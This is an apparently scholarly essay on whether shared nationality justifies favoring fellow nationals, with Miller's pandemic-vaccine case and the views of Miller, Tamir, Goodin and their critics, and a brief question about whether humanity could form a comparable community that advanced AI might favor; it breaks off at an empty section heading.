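# National community as a ground for favoring fellow nationals, and whether humanity could be such a community

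## What it means to favor fellow nationals

National partiality means giving more weight to the interests of people in one's own nation than to the equal interests of people outside it. Liberal nationalists, who hold that national loyalty is valuable and compatible with individual rights, defend a limited form of it. Their critics consider it arbitrary favoritism. Governments take a side in this dispute whenever they decide how much of a scarce good to send abroad.

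The political philosopher David Miller described one such decision in 2007, in a passage that Beaton, Gadomski and colleagues (2021) quote in *Crisis Nationalism*. In a flu pandemic, a government has only enough vaccine for a limited number of vulnerable people. It can treat every vulnerable person at home and export whatever remains, or it can send doses to the people in most danger, some of whom live abroad. Miller thinks the government does no wrong by treating its own people first, even though those abroad will get nothing from their own health services.

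During COVID-19, the favoritism in the thought experiment became real policy. According to *Nationalism in Times of Crisis* (Nguyen 2021), affluent countries had bought 54 percent of vaccine doses by April 2021, enough to cover their populations twice, while poorer countries could cover about a third of theirs. This goes well beyond Miller's case, in which the surplus leaves the country. *How Can We Prevent a Resurgence of Vaccine Nationalism?* (2025) gives the opposing principle from medical ethics, that those at highest risk come first, wherever they live. That principle fits cosmopolitanism, the view that every human being has equal moral standing and that national borders do not by themselves change what people owe one another. What about sharing a nation, if anything, could make it right to treat the less endangered patient first?

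### Nations and states

Miller uses "compatriots" and "fellow citizens" interchangeably in this passage, but the two terms may not refer to the same people. A state consists of the political institutions that make and enforce law in a territory. A nation is a group whose members believe they belong together, share a history and a public culture (their shared and debated understandings of how to live together), and want to govern themselves. A nation may have no state, or may share one with other nations.

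The best-known attempt to say what a nation is comes from *What is a Nation?*, a lecture the French historian Ernest Renan gave at the Sorbonne in 1882. Renan argued that race does not define a nation, because France is Celtic, Iberian and Germanic at once. He rejected language too, because the Swiss are one nation with three or four languages, while the English and the Americans share a language without forming a single nation. Common interests lead to trade treaties, but he did not think a customs union could be a fatherland. He concluded that a nation rests on shared memories and on its members' present wish to go on living together, and he called its existence "a daily plebiscite". The memories need not be accurate. Renan thought that forgetting, and even historical error, helped to make nations, as when every French citizen has forgotten the massacre of St. Bartholomew's Day. He considered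 Austria a state but not a nation, because its Habsburg rulers had kept their peoples apart, and the Czechs and Germans in Bohemia had not mixed.

Shared memories and a will to stay together are not quite enough to make a nation. The Amish have both, and few people would count them as one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism*, members must also believe that something politically relevant sets them apart from their neighbors, and the belief cannot be wholly false. They must also want to control their own affairs, but that wish is not enough by itself. A large majority of Texans could declare that they wanted independence without settling whether Texas is a nation.

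The English philosopher John Stuart Mill had already included the wish for self-government in his definition of a nationality. In *Of Nationality, as Connected with Representative Government* (1861), he defined it as a portion of mankind whose members have sympathies with one another that they do not have with anyone else. These sympathies lead them to cooperate more willingly among themselves than with outsiders, and to want a government of their own. Of the many causes of this feeling, Mill thought the strongest was a common political history, with pride and humiliation over the same events, but he held that no single cause was indispensable. Sicilians felt quite distinct from Neapolitans despite having the same religion and almost the same language.

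Neither writer explains how millions of people who never meet come to feel this way about one another. Benedict Anderson (1983) took up this problem in *Imagined Communities*. He defined the nation as an imagined political community, imagined because the members of even the smallest nation will never know most of the others, yet each pictures their fellowship. In his view people imagine every community larger than a village where everyone knows everyone, and perhaps those villages too, so he did not mean that nations are fake. Part of his explanation is commercial. Early publishers sold Latin books to a small readership across Europe. After about a century and a half they had saturated that market, so they turned to the far larger number of people who read only their own language. People who shared a printed language could then begin to think of themselves as a public.

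His point applies to the vaccine. The official who allocates the doses does not know the recipients, and the recipients mostly do not know each other. Any defense of favoring fellow nationals therefore cannot rest on personal acquaintance.

### The idea of nationality

The existence of nations does not by itself imply that anyone owes anyone anything. Nationalism adds further beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Miller, identifies three at its core. The first is that nations are real and valuable, so a person who would be sorry to see their nation dissolve is not deluded. The second is that fellow nationals have special duties to one another that they do not have to human beings in general. The third is that nations have a claim to self-determination, meaning control over their own affairs through decisions that members can see as theirs. Self-determination may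 or may not require a nation to have its own state.

People can hold some of these beliefs without the others. Mill thought that a strong sentiment of nationality made a prima facie case for a common government, which is close to the third belief. But he rejected any broad distinction between what we owe to a fellow countryman and what we owe to a human being, agreeing that such a distinction was "more worthy of savages than of civilised beings". He also thought that a Breton gained by absorption into the French nation, which is hard to reconcile with the first belief, at least for small nations.

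The vaccine case depends on the second belief. If it is true, a nation is an ethical community, a group whose members owe one another duties they do not owe to people in general. This doctrine is weaker than what many historians mean by nationalism. *Nationalism* (Garner 2022) describes a "core" version whose adherents hold that loyalty to the nation outranks every other loyalty. Someone can accept that fellow nationals have special claims and still think that a friend, or a foreigner in mortal danger, sometimes comes first.

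### Partiality and associative duties

Partiality means giving someone's interests more weight than the equal interests of others because of one's relation to that person. A doctor who treats her sister before another patient because her sister is sicker is therefore not being partial.

Friendship is the usual model of justified partiality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* gives a simple example. Peter and Paul can each buy Mary a dinner that she will enjoy, and her enjoyment gives both of them a reason to do it. If only Peter is her friend, he has a further reason, even if Paul could more easily afford the dinner.

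When a reason of this sort amounts to a duty, philosophers call it an associative duty. It arises from the relationship itself, not from a promise, a benefit received or the other person's need. A man in a bar who sees somebody poison a stranger's drink has to warn the stranger, but this duty is not associative, because he would owe the same warning to anybody. If he has promised to remind an acquaintance about giving up alcohol for Lent, he owes the reminder to that one person, but because of the promise. Friends have an associative duty to help each other in trouble, even though neither promised to.

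A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results alone, can also advise Peter to look after Mary, because people usually know what their friends need and a friend's neglect hurts more than a stranger's. But if Peter could produce one unit more of good overall by helping a stranger, the consequentialist must send him to the stranger, and on this view the friendship itself gives him no reason to hesitate. Defenders of associative duties think the friendship does give him a reason. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, as Abizadeh and Gilabert (2008) report in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, holds that valuable relationships create "underived" responsibilities, which do not get their force from a more general duty. Lazar (2016), in *The Justification of Associative Duties*, describes duties of this kind as pro tanto requirements,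 meaning that they carry weight in a conflict without always deciding it.

Liberal nationalists extend this idea from friends to fellow nationals. The extension is far from obvious, since a person can choose her friends and know them well, but cannot choose several million compatriots or know them well. Miller therefore sets conditions that a relationship must meet before it creates such duties. One is that the relationship is valuable in itself.

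### Citizenship and the division of labor

Even if nations created no duties, a government might have good reason to favor its own patients because they are citizens. Citizens take part in a common scheme in which each benefits when the others obey the law and pay their taxes, so each owes the same in return. These reciprocal duties hold between any two participants, whatever their nation. In Renan's Bohemia, a Czech and a German subject to the same courts and taxes would have had duties of citizenship toward each other. Duties of nationality would have grouped people differently, and the German might have had them toward other Germans across the border in Saxony.

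Where nation and state do coincide, the appeal to nationality can look redundant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on nationalism gives two replies. Shared nationality may explain why a group is entitled to set up a scheme of mutual benefit that excludes outsiders. It may also explain why members go beyond strict reciprocity and provide for people in need who will never contribute as much as they receive. The first reply seems more important for the vaccine case. Reciprocity determines what participants owe one another only once it is clear who the participants are, and the excluded foreigner is objecting to being left out of that group.

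The political theorist Robert Goodin (1988) offers another rival view in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, arguing that duties to compatriots derive from duties that everyone has toward everyone. Bathers on a crowded beach all have a duty to save a drowning swimmer, but they would get in each other's way if they all tried, so they do better to appoint a lifeguard. In Goodin's view, states divide up general duties in the same way.

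Miller's last stipulation is that the more vulnerable foreigners will get no vaccine from their own health services. For Miller, this leaves the government's priority for its own people intact. Goodin's view implies that it undermines that priority, because a state may press its own citizens' claims only on the presumption that everyone else has a protector too. When someone's protector fails, all states together become responsible for that person. An associative duty, by contrast, does not depend on how well the rest of the system works, although other duties may outweigh it.

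### Permitted or required

Miller writes that giving compatriots priority for the vaccine "does not seem wrong", which is a cautious claim about what a government may do. Beaton and colleagues define moral partiality more broadly, as a permission or even an obligation to favor some people over others.

The two claims differ on whether citizens have grounds for complaint when their government does not favor them. Suppose a government sends its scarce vaccine doses to the people in greatest danger abroad, and an elderly citizen at home goes without and falls ill. If partiality is only permitted, she has been unlucky and the government has perhaps been generous, but if it is required, the government has wronged her. Ferguson and Caplan (2020) take something like the second position, arguing that limited national partiality in allocating vaccines is part of justice rather than an obstacle to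 it, because people have duties that come with their roles and communities.

A permission to favor fellow nationals is easier to establish than a duty to do so. A woman may leave her savings to a favorite nephew without owing them to him, and someone could hold that a nation may likewise give its vaccine to its own members. An argument from associative duties must also show that fellow nationals can demand to be favored.

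### From the nation to humanity

Some people want advanced AI to serve humanity and to favor it, giving human interests more weight than the equal interests of animals, or of conscious machines if any come to exist. Nearly all humans are strangers to one another and to the AI's makers, so family and friendship are poor models for defending this preference. The nation is philosophers' best-developed model of a large group of strangers who may favor one another. If a common history, a public culture and self-government can justify Danes in favoring Danes, perhaps something similar could justify humans in favoring humans, and in building machines that do the same.

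Anderson gives a reason to doubt that humanity could form a community like a nation. He held that people always imagine a nation as limited, with other nations beyond its borders, and wrote that "No nation imagines itself coterminous with mankind". Even the most messianic nationalists, he observed, do not dream of the whole human race joining their nation. His remark is about existing nations and does not prove that a community of all human beings is impossible. But such a community would need what Renan required of a nation, common memories and a wish to go on living together, and it would have to acquire them with no neighboring nation to set itself apart from.

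## David Miller's case: the nation as an ethical community

David Miller defended national partiality in a 1988 article, developed the defense in his book *On Nationality* (1995), and returned to it in 2005 to state when members of any group owe one another something extra. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy (2023) distinguishes three ways of justifying special duties to compatriots. Instrumental and institutional accounts derive these duties from general duties of justice, while relational accounts base them directly on the relationship between compatriots. Miller's account is relational, unlike Goodin's lifeguard argument, which begins with duties that everyone owes to everyone.

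Miller's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some duties arise from relationships themselves and do not derive from a more general duty.
2. Members of a group have such duties to one another if the relationship is valuable in itself, if the duties are integral to it, and if it is not inherently unjust.
3. A nation is a community with shared belief and mutual commitment, a history, an active character, a territory and a distinct public culture.
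4. Nations of this kind meet the conditions in premise 2.
5. So fellow nationals have duties to one another that they do not have to human beings in general.
6. The nation's public culture settles what those duties are.

### Relationships as a source of duty

Miller calls the view he opposes ethical universalism. A universalist starts from abstract principles that hold for any rational person, such as a duty to relieve suffering, and works out what they require in a particular case. A particularist, in Miller's sense, thinks memberships and attachments matter morally in their own right, as Peter's friendship with Mary does for defenders of associative duties.

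Dimova-Cookson's *Do We Owe More to Fellow Nationals?* (2014) attributes two complaints about universalism to Miller. The first is that universalists separate moral agency from personal identity, as though people could work out their duties without asking who they are and where they belong. The second is that they separate moral agency from motivation, and expect people to act on rational conviction more than ordinary people can. Most people find it easier to help relatives and colleagues, and Miller thinks ethics has to accommodate such feelings. In *On Nationality*, he argues that an ethics of special relationships better motivates people to pursue justice because it connects their duties to their identity.

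The complaint about motivation does not by itself show that people have special duties to fellow nationals, because a strong feeling of loyalty is at most a reason to ask whether the relationship justifies it. People also feel warmer toward those who look like them or went to the same school, and few would say that these feelings create duties.

Particularism has difficulties too. If every relationship brings its own demands, and there is no higher standpoint from which to rank them, a woman torn between her union and her family may have no way to choose between them. Particularists can also seem unable to demand impartiality. Miller replies that being impartial means applying a rule evenhandedly, and that the rule itself can come from a particular community. A housing officer who gives apartments to the town's longest-waiting residents is impartial even though only residents may apply. Dimova-Cookson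 thinks this reply concedes a good deal to the universalist, because the officer must also ignore it if an applicant is her cousin, and particularists consider that sort of relationship important.

Human rights raise a related problem, since people have them whatever groups they belong to. Seven argues in *David Miller's Nationalism* that Miller cannot consistently endorse human rights given his particularism. The charge would succeed if Miller held that all duties come from relationships, but his case for national duties requires only that some do. By 2005 he was defending a two-level view, on which people have duties to all human beings and further duties to those with whom they have the right kind of attachment.

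### Five features of a nation

Particularism alone does not settle which relationships create duties, so Miller also has to say what connects fellow nationals. Føllesdal's critique of Miller, *The Future Soul of Europe*, quotes the five features that Miller uses in *On Nationality* to distinguish nationality from other collective sources of identity.

The first feature of a nation is shared belief and mutual commitment. Fellow nationals think that they belong together and expect things from one another because of it, and each believes that the others do too. Left-handed people, by contrast, only have a trait in common. The second feature is extension in history. Members see themselves as heirs to a tradition that they will pass on, and they can appeal to sacrifices that earlier members made for one another. A nation is also active, in that it can make decisions and act as a group, which is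 part of why Miller thinks it can be responsible for the results.

The fourth feature is a homeland that the nation permanently occupies or hopes to occupy. Miller uses it to explain why a nation must be, or aspire to be, a political community. A religious community scattered over several continents could have strong commitments and a long history without wanting to govern any territory.

The fifth is a distinct public culture. *In Defence of Nationality*, which gave an earlier version of the list, referred to the members' "distinct traits", which sounds more like the old idea of national character. By 1995 Miller preferred to write of a common public culture, which he contrasted with private culture, the beliefs and tastes people share within a family, social class or ethnic group. Two Danes may worship differently and listen to different music, and still understand a dispute over pensions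 in much the same way.

The line between public and private culture is not very clear. Miller allows that a language, a landscape or a musical tradition can become part of a national identity, and he thinks the state may then favor it. He also considers the Scots and the Welsh part of a single British nation, so the public culture must be loose enough to include both yet distinct from the public cultures of other nations. Føllesdal finds no convincing account in Miller of what belongs in the public culture.

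It is also unclear whether all five features help to create duties. Mutual commitment, a common past and a public culture plausibly do, but a homeland seems to matter more for the claim to self-government. Føllesdal asks why a group should need territorial ambitions if the point of nationality is that members can rely on one another.

### A friendship, a gang and a nation

Miller's 2005 conditions for special duties apply to groups of any kind. As *Duties to nations*, an unsigned teaching handout, presents them, someone attached to a group has a special duty to its members if and only if the relationship is intrinsically valuable, the duty is essential to the relationship, and injustice is not essential to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a relationship is intrinsically valuable if being involved in it in itself makes people's lives go better, apart from any further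 benefits it brings them.

Friendship meets these conditions easily. Having friends improves a person's life even if they bring her no material advantage. Someone who enjoyed her company for years and then refused to visit her in the hospital was never much of a friend, so the duty to help is part of the relationship. Two people can also be friends without wronging each other or anybody else.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Miller, denies that special obligations can arise within criminal gangs or the Ku Klux Klan. Gangs fail the condition about injustice because their members come together in order to rob or threaten people. They are excluded even though members may enjoy a comradeship that they would not trade for money, and even though a gang in which nobody had to protect anybody would hardly be a gang. A member who refuses to hide a murder weapon for another has therefore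 not failed in a duty, even a weak one that other reasons outweigh.

The condition of intrinsic value is the hardest for the nation to meet. According to *Duties to nations*, Miller argues that if members experience their nation as valuable in itself, this justifies the belief that it is, unless a compelling argument shows that the experience misleads them. Many people feel this way about their nationality, but a Klansman may feel the same way about the Klan, so the feeling is weak evidence.

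The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a more specific account, which values active participation in a community that has produced benefits over generations, rather than the benefits themselves. If a Canadian moved abroad and a foundation sent her a yearly check worth as much as Canadian health care, she would have the benefit but no part in providing it for others. It is less clear whether having that part is valuable for its own sake. The philosopher Jeff McMahan doubts that members of a nation have enough in common, while Thomas Hurka thinks the good they have done together can make up for their lack of closeness.

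Nations meet the condition about integral duties more easily, perhaps too easily, because Miller's definition of a nation includes mutual commitment. A population whose members acknowledged no duties to one another would not be a nation. But people can acknowledge duties they do not have, as members of the gang do, so the definition guarantees only that fellow nationals believe they owe one another something. To show that they are right, Miller still has to show that the relationship is valuable.

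The remaining condition, about injustice, excludes only groups that are unjust by their nature. Nations have committed terrible injustices, but families can be unjust too, and hardly anyone concludes that family membership creates no duties. Some critics argue that nations are unjust by their nature because every nation claims the right to keep outsiders from the resources in its territory, even when this severely harms those outsiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that these critics may be begging the question, because whether the exclusion is unjust depends on how much priority a nation may give its own members, which is the point in dispute. This seems a fair answer to a critic who simply assumes that justice requires global equality, but it leaves open whether nations are unjust by their nature.

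Even if nations meet all the conditions, Miller's argument may not apply to everyone in a state. *Duties to nations* reports an objection from R. Child (2011) about residents who do not identify with any nation. They have no attachment from which national duties could arise, yet the state expects them to pay the same taxes as everyone else. Miller would have to say that they owe those taxes as citizens.

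### How public culture gives the duties their content

Friends usually have a fair idea of what they owe one another, but fellow nationals know almost nothing about most of the people to whom they owe loyalty. They may be willing to die for their country and still not know what that loyalty requires of them in peacetime. Miller argues that the public culture specifies these obligations.

Arden and Corra are two imaginary nations of equal wealth. A war and the long political argument that followed it convinced the people of Arden that they owe one another medical treatment, whoever needs it and whatever it costs. The people of Corra have come to believe that they owe one another good schools and protection from destitution, but that households should insure themselves against illness. Two equally ill men, one in each country, need dialysis that they cannot afford. On Miller's account, if the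 people of Arden refuse to pay, the man there can complain that they are failing in a duty to him. The man in Corra has no such complaint about dialysis, although he would have one if his fellow nationals closed his daughter's school. The men's claims differ only because their nations have come to hold different beliefs about what members owe one another.

The man in Corra cannot demand dialysis as a Corran, but he may have other claims. Miller accepts that there are human rights, so if dialysis falls under a human right to basic medical care, the man can demand it as a human being.

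Dimova-Cookson explains that Miller thinks of public culture as the accumulated result of past political debates, not just current opinion. It therefore changes slowly, and people can invoke it against their rulers. If a new government in Arden stops paying for dialysis, patients can appeal to an understanding that the government did not create and cannot quickly abolish. But the culture is also open to argument. The sick man in Corra can point out that his fellow nationals refuse to let a child's education depend on her parents' income, and ask why they let her father's survival depend on it.

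Nationality also loosens the strict reciprocity of citizenship, under which people expect to benefit in proportion to what they contribute. Under strict reciprocity, a worker who pays 8,000 dollars a year in health taxes can expect care worth about 8,000 dollars on average, and a woman whose disability has always kept her from working can expect nothing. If the two are fellow nationals, Miller thinks, the worker might pay 10,000 dollars, knowing that 2,000 of it goes to people like her. The worker would not regard the 2,000 dollars as a pure loss, because it helps sustain relationships from which he too stands to benefit to some degree, and because he sees his own welfare as tied to the community's.

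In a passage from *On Nationality* that Føllesdal quotes, Miller goes further by claiming that citizenship properly includes redistribution only because citizens already have obligations of nationality. This is hard to accept. Føllesdal defends a rival view, liberal contractualism, which he finds in writers such as John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. On this view, institutions are legitimate only if they satisfy principles that the people affected would agree to as free and equal persons. The disabled woman would hardly agree to a scheme that left her with nothing, so a contractualist can defend her share without appealing to nationality. Miller may still be right that people pay more willingly for fellow nationals, but nationality would then only help motivate them to do what justice already requires.

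### Whether a majority can believe a duty into existence

If people in Arden owe one another medical care because they have come to believe that they do, then it seems that a nation's beliefs could create or remove any duty. Miller says something like this about national identity. When discussing whether a nation needs its own currency, he writes that a collective belief that something is essential to the identity "comes very close to making it so". The danger is greater with duties, because a nation's members may have long believed that women must care for their families and that nobody owes women an education.

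Miller answers that the charge of merely endorsing tradition does not apply insofar as a public culture comes from rational reflection to which all members can contribute as equals. In the nation just described, men settled the question without women, so the result lacks the authority such reflection would give it. In his earlier paper, Miller also denied that social obligations become subjective if sentiments help constitute the nation.

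More recently, in *The Coherence of Liberal Nationalism*, Miller has explained how debate over national identity should work. Nobody should be a privileged guardian of that identity, and new arrivals and younger people should be able to challenge it. People can also belong without accepting every part of it. Those who disagree can sometimes find an ingenious compromise, as South Africa did after 1994 with a flag that combines the colors of the African National Congress with those of the Dutch and British settlers, and an anthem whose words move between five languages. But a country cannot be half a monarchy and half a republic. On questions like that, Miller says, the majority must prevail, and he admits that the losers may no longer recognize the country they once belonged to.

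The requirement of equal footing deals with the nation that silenced its women, but this moral standard does not come from any nation's public culture, and a nation could reject it. Dimova-Cookson makes the related point that deliberation has a universalizing tendency, because people who deliberate have to reconcile the different values of their smaller communities. She compares Miller with the British idealist Bernard Bosanquet, who also thought that morality takes shape within particular communities but would trust patriotism only when it went with a love of things like kindness, beauty and truth, which nobody loses by sharing. Bosanquet thus judges a nation's patriotism by what the nation values, while Miller looks mainly at how its members came to value it.

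A fair procedure can have a cruel outcome. Corrans might debate for a generation, with disabled people taking a full part, and still decide that those who cannot work should get nothing. For Miller, human rights set a minimum below which no public culture can push anyone. Above that minimum, he seems committed to saying that the nation's settled view determines what its members owe each other. If so, a disabled Corran who had argued her case and lost could claim nothing beyond that minimum from her fellow nationals.

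Føllesdal objects that a culture can specify what a duty requires without fully justifying it. To justify a duty to follow an institution's rules, he thinks, one must show that the institution is just, that it exists in one's own society, and that its rules apply to oneself. History and culture help to show the last two, but not that the institution is just. On this view, someone in Arden would have to help pay for dialysis because justice permits or requires such a scheme and because Arden has this one. Miller can agree with part of this, since his condition about inherent injustice is also a general test. But Føllesdal uses membership to identify which just institutions a person must support, while Miller thinks belonging to a valuable community is itself a reason to do more for its members.

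### National myths

A public culture includes beliefs about the past, and some of them are false. Renan thought that historical error helped to create nations, and Miller agrees that national identities typically contain a good deal of myth, but he defends the myths. *Historical Truth, National Myths and Liberal Democracy* (Abizadeh 2004) examines passages in which Miller argues that it may not be rational to give up a false belief that helps to support valuable social relations. In his view, national myths encourage people to live up to their ancestors' virtues and reassure them that their community has a real continuity between generations.

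Abizadeh asks how a sacrifice that nobody made could oblige anyone to give something in return. Suppose people on Arden's coast support farm subsidies out of gratitude, because they believe inland farmers fed their grandparents through a famine. If historians discover that the farmers sold the grain abroad, the coastal people no longer have that reason to help farmers, though they may still have other good ones.

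He also worries that powerful groups can use national myths to protect their position. One story that supports American unity is that Hawaii joined the United States voluntarily. Scholars have shown that the United States annexed it by force, which may affect the American claim to govern the islands. If nobody may challenge a myth by showing that it is false, the people it harms lose one of their best arguments.

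Miller replies that the important difference is between identities that emerge from open debate and identities that rulers impose by repression and indoctrination. He adds that myths which emerge from open debate are "very unlikely indeed to involve the outright denial of historical fact". Abizadeh thinks Miller is probably right about this, but for a reason that undermines Miller's position. He argues that open debate removes falsehoods because the participants are trying to find out what happened. If they were instead looking for the most useful version of history, and everyone knew this, nobody would believe the result and the myth would be useless. If only a few people knew, they would have to deceive the rest about both the past and the purpose of the debate, and the participants would no longer be equals.

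Abizadeh constructs a case that is as favorable to lying as possible. A democracy made up of two groups has just won a defensive war, and its citizens discover that many members of the minority betrayed them under threat of death. Everyone would be better off if later generations never learned of it, so the citizens vote to forge the records. Abizadeh still thinks the forgery conflicts with liberal principles, because it restricts what future citizens can know, and their interests may turn out to be different. He concedes that such cases are a real problem for liberal democracy.

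The philosopher David Archard, who defended nationalism against this kind of criticism in 1995, observed that myths tend to survive rational criticism. Abizadeh agrees, but he does not think this entitles a state to protect myths from challenge.

Some myths contain no falsehoods but leave facts out. Every history does this, so Abizadeh asks whether the missing facts matter for the story's purpose. A history of relations between French and English settlers in Canada may reasonably say little about Aboriginal peoples. But a history of how "two founding nations" created Canada, meant to tell Canadians who they are, needs to say more about them, because the founding looks much less consensual once they are included. Other myths make no claim about history. Many Jews and Christians value biblical stories that they do not consider historically true, and Abizadeh has no objection to national legends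 that people understand in the same way.

Miller's later position is close to this. In *The Coherence of Liberal Nationalism*, Miller expects a nation to change what it remembers and forgets as it redefines itself. New heroes and villains emerge, and people take a more critical view of old triumphs. His view does not require anyone to defend a claim about the past after historians have disproved it.

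How much this damages his argument for national duties depends on what those duties rest on. Two friends who misremember how they met still have to help each other. If one of them has spent years returning a favor for a rescue that never took place, he can stop, and they may remain friends. Similarly, the people on Arden's coast can lose a particular debt to the farmers and keep the duties that come from belonging to a valuable community. But Miller still needs some of the history to be true. If membership is valuable because people take part in something that earlier generations built, those generations must have built it.

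## Yael Tamir and Michael Walzer: belonging and shared meanings

In Miller's account, people have duties to fellow nationals only if membership in the nation is valuable and injustice is not essential to it. Yael Tamir, an Israeli philosopher who studied with Isaiah Berlin, drops the condition about injustice. In *Liberal Nationalism* (1993), she derives these duties from the sense of belonging itself. Ten years earlier, in *Spheres of Justice*, the American political theorist Michael Walzer had started instead from what communities share out among their members, and pointed out that they must first decide who the members are.

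### Choosing a culture

Liberals value people's ability to choose how to live, but nationality usually comes with birth. Tamir (1993), in *Nemzeti identitásválasztás és a kultúrához való jog*, the Hungarian translation of her book's second chapter, deals with this conflict by describing a "contextual" individual. Such a person can reflect on her life and change it, but only because a culture has given her standards to judge by. For example, a woman who leaves the strict church of her childhood may judge it by ideas of honesty and kindness she learned in its Sunday school.

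The philosopher Margaret MacDonald stated an obvious objection in 1949 when she wrote that being born in England or France is an accident, and that only being human is essential to a person. Tamir replies that even if a person could have had a different nationality, it doesn't follow that she could have had none. Similarly, a child born in Lyon could have grown up speaking Finnish, but she would still have grown up speaking a particular language.

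Tamir uses "nation" to mean something close to a culture. Kirloskar-Steinbach (2001), in *Liberal Nationalism*, a critique with the same title as Tamir's book, explains that a nation's members must be aware of themselves as a group and share some features, such as a religion, a language or a territory. Tamir doesn't require any particular feature, whereas Miller requires a homeland.

Tamir derives a right to culture from all this. People have an interest in living by the national culture they have chosen, and she thinks the interest is weighty enough to put others under a duty to let them. Tamir argues that a culture can guide only those who accept it. So even if cultures are valuable because they help people to live autonomously, a government could not serve that end by working out which ones do this best and coaxing everybody out of the rest. A government that talked Mill's Breton out of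 his parents' way of life would not have given him a better one, because he cannot live by Parisian values that he hardly knows and does not respect. Outsiders may not assign anyone to a culture either. A minority may ask for a district of its own, but the district is a ghetto if the majority demands that the minority live there.

Tamir's disagreement with the American philosopher Michael Sandel shows how much she relies on choice. Simcha Goldman, an observant Jew and a captain in the US Air Force, wanted to wear a skullcap on duty at a hospital. The Air Force refused, and the Supreme Court took its side. Sandel thought the Court had mistaken a religious duty, which Goldman could not escape, for a preference. Tamir agrees that the Court misunderstood religion, but she thinks Goldman could have stopped practicing. Nobody could then have made him wear the skullcap on the ground that he was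 born a Jew. If he had converted to Judaism the month before, his request would have been just as strong.

Tamir separates choices that shape a person's identity from ordinary preferences, so culture can deserve special protection even if it is a choice. An employer with Jewish or Muslim workers should offer something besides pork in the canteen, but does not have to provide Japanese food for a worker who likes it. Other claims can still outweigh cultural ones. Aboriginal people who need land for their way of life should come before a golf course, but they have a weaker case against a persecuted religious group with nowhere else to build a place of worship.

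The argument so far shows that people need cultural resources, which might come from many places. Jeremy Waldron made this objection to Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher whose views are close to Tamir's. Lichtenberg (1996), in *How Liberal Can Nationalism Be?*, quotes Waldron's description of a San Franciscan of Irish descent who learns Spanish, eats Chinese food and listens to Verdi sung by a Maori princess on Japanese equipment. Lichtenberg points out that he can mix these things only because other people have kept them distinct. She also thinks belonging has a simpler value than Kymlicka suggests. Most people feel at home in their native culture because of its language, smells and many trivial customs, even if they admire another culture more. This explains the value of belonging better than the appeal to options does, though Waldron's man presumably feels at home in San Francisco.

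### Godwin's question

A right to culture is a claim against governments and neighbors, and it does not imply that Danes owe more to each other than to Peruvians. Tamir argues that fellow nationals do owe each other more in the chapter "The Magic Pronoun 'My'". The title comes from the English philosopher William Godwin, who in 1793 imagined a fire from which one could save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings would benefit thousands, or the archbishop's chambermaid. Godwin would have saved Fénelon, and he thought the answer should be the same if the chambermaid were his own wife or mother. He asked what "magic" there was in the pronoun "my" that it should overturn an impartial judgment.

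Tamir denies that people can judge their own attachments from an entirely neutral standpoint. She also gives positive reasons for partiality, which Kirloskar-Steinbach divides into an appeal to intuition and an argument about self-realization. The appeal to intuition is that people feel they have reason to favor those with whom they share their lives. The argument about self-realization is that life is too short for anyone to do everything she might want to do, so people make up for it by identifying with others. A woman who will never compose a symphony or cross Greenland on skis can take some pride in the fellow nationals who do. People who identify with one another share joys and sorrows, and this leads them to care for one another. Nobody can identify with all of humanity in this way, so Tamir concludes that complete impartiality is impossible.

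Duties to fellow nationals do not require affection for anyone in particular. A Dane may dislike most of the Danes he has met and still have these duties, because they come from his attachment to the nation. In Tamir's words, "Identity generates obligations and obligations define identity".

Kirloskar-Steinbach finds neither argument convincing. Many people have also had the intuition that other nations are inferior, and the philosopher Daniel Weinstock warns that intuitions about national partiality may be products of unjust institutions. Against the argument about self-realization, she objects that a person can benefit from a culture without having any duty to prefer its other members. She adds that if members help one another for their own gain, they may neglect the old and the sick, who cannot give much back. That point seems unfair to Tamir, since people often identify with a disabled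 brother or an aging parent who will never help them in return.

Godwin could grant that people identify with their own nation and still deny that they should act on that identification when somebody else needs more help. To answer him, Tamir has to show that giving extra weight to fellow members is part of belonging, as it is part of friendship. But this would only show that someone who wants to belong must accept the duties. Whether belonging to a nation is worth the burden on the member and on everyone she passes over depends on the value of national membership, and the feeling of belonging does not establish that value.

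Tamir does limit how far people may favor fellow members. Kirloskar-Steinbach reports her rule that when members and strangers both need help and only one side can be helped, the members come first, unless the strangers' needs are "significantly more urgent". Among the members, one must be impartial. In Miller's vaccine case, if the flu would kill one in a hundred of the vulnerable people at home and one in ten of those abroad, Tamir's rule seems to require sending the doses abroad, while Miller would let the government keep them. Kirloskar-Steinbach doubts that the rule would have this effect in practice, because people in need tend to think their own need is the pressing one. A nation could always declare that everyone else was equally badly off.

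### Obligations in the Mafia

Kirloskar-Steinbach also notes that for Tamir, associative duties do not depend on the moral worth of the group. Critics of associative duties have long objected that this sort of claim seems to bind people to deeply unjust groups. If belonging is enough, members of the Mafia, who certainly feel they belong, have duties to one another.

Tamir accepts that members of the Mafia have associative obligations to one another, but replies that other moral duties can override them. Suppose a gangster's partner has died and the widow needs someone to drive her to the hospital every week. It is natural to say that the gangster owes her this because of his partner. Miller cannot explain that duty by membership, since his condition about inherent injustice excludes criminal gangs altogether. If the gang then asks the same man to frighten a witness, Tamir can say that he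 must refuse, because his duty to the witness is far stronger.

But Tamir must also say that the gangster had a duty to frighten the witness, or at least some reason to do so that a stranger would not have had. When a duty is outweighed, people usually owe something to the person they let down. A doctor who misses her daughter's recital because of an emergency should apologize to her daughter, but a gangster who refuses to threaten a witness owes his colleagues no apology.

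Tamir could avoid this result by testing each duty separately. The man would then have a duty to drive the widow but no duty to intimidate anyone, because loyalty cannot create a duty to do wrong. This would apply Miller's condition to particular acts instead of whole groups, and it seems better than either of their positions. But it would still give a liberal nationalist little to be proud of, because Danes would have duties to one another on the same ground as gangsters do, and those duties would not be evidence that being Danish is a good thing. As Kirloskar-Steinbach notes, Tamir cannot follow Hurka in giving national partiality an objective basis, because she has made the group's moral worth irrelevant.

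### What changed in *Why Nationalism*

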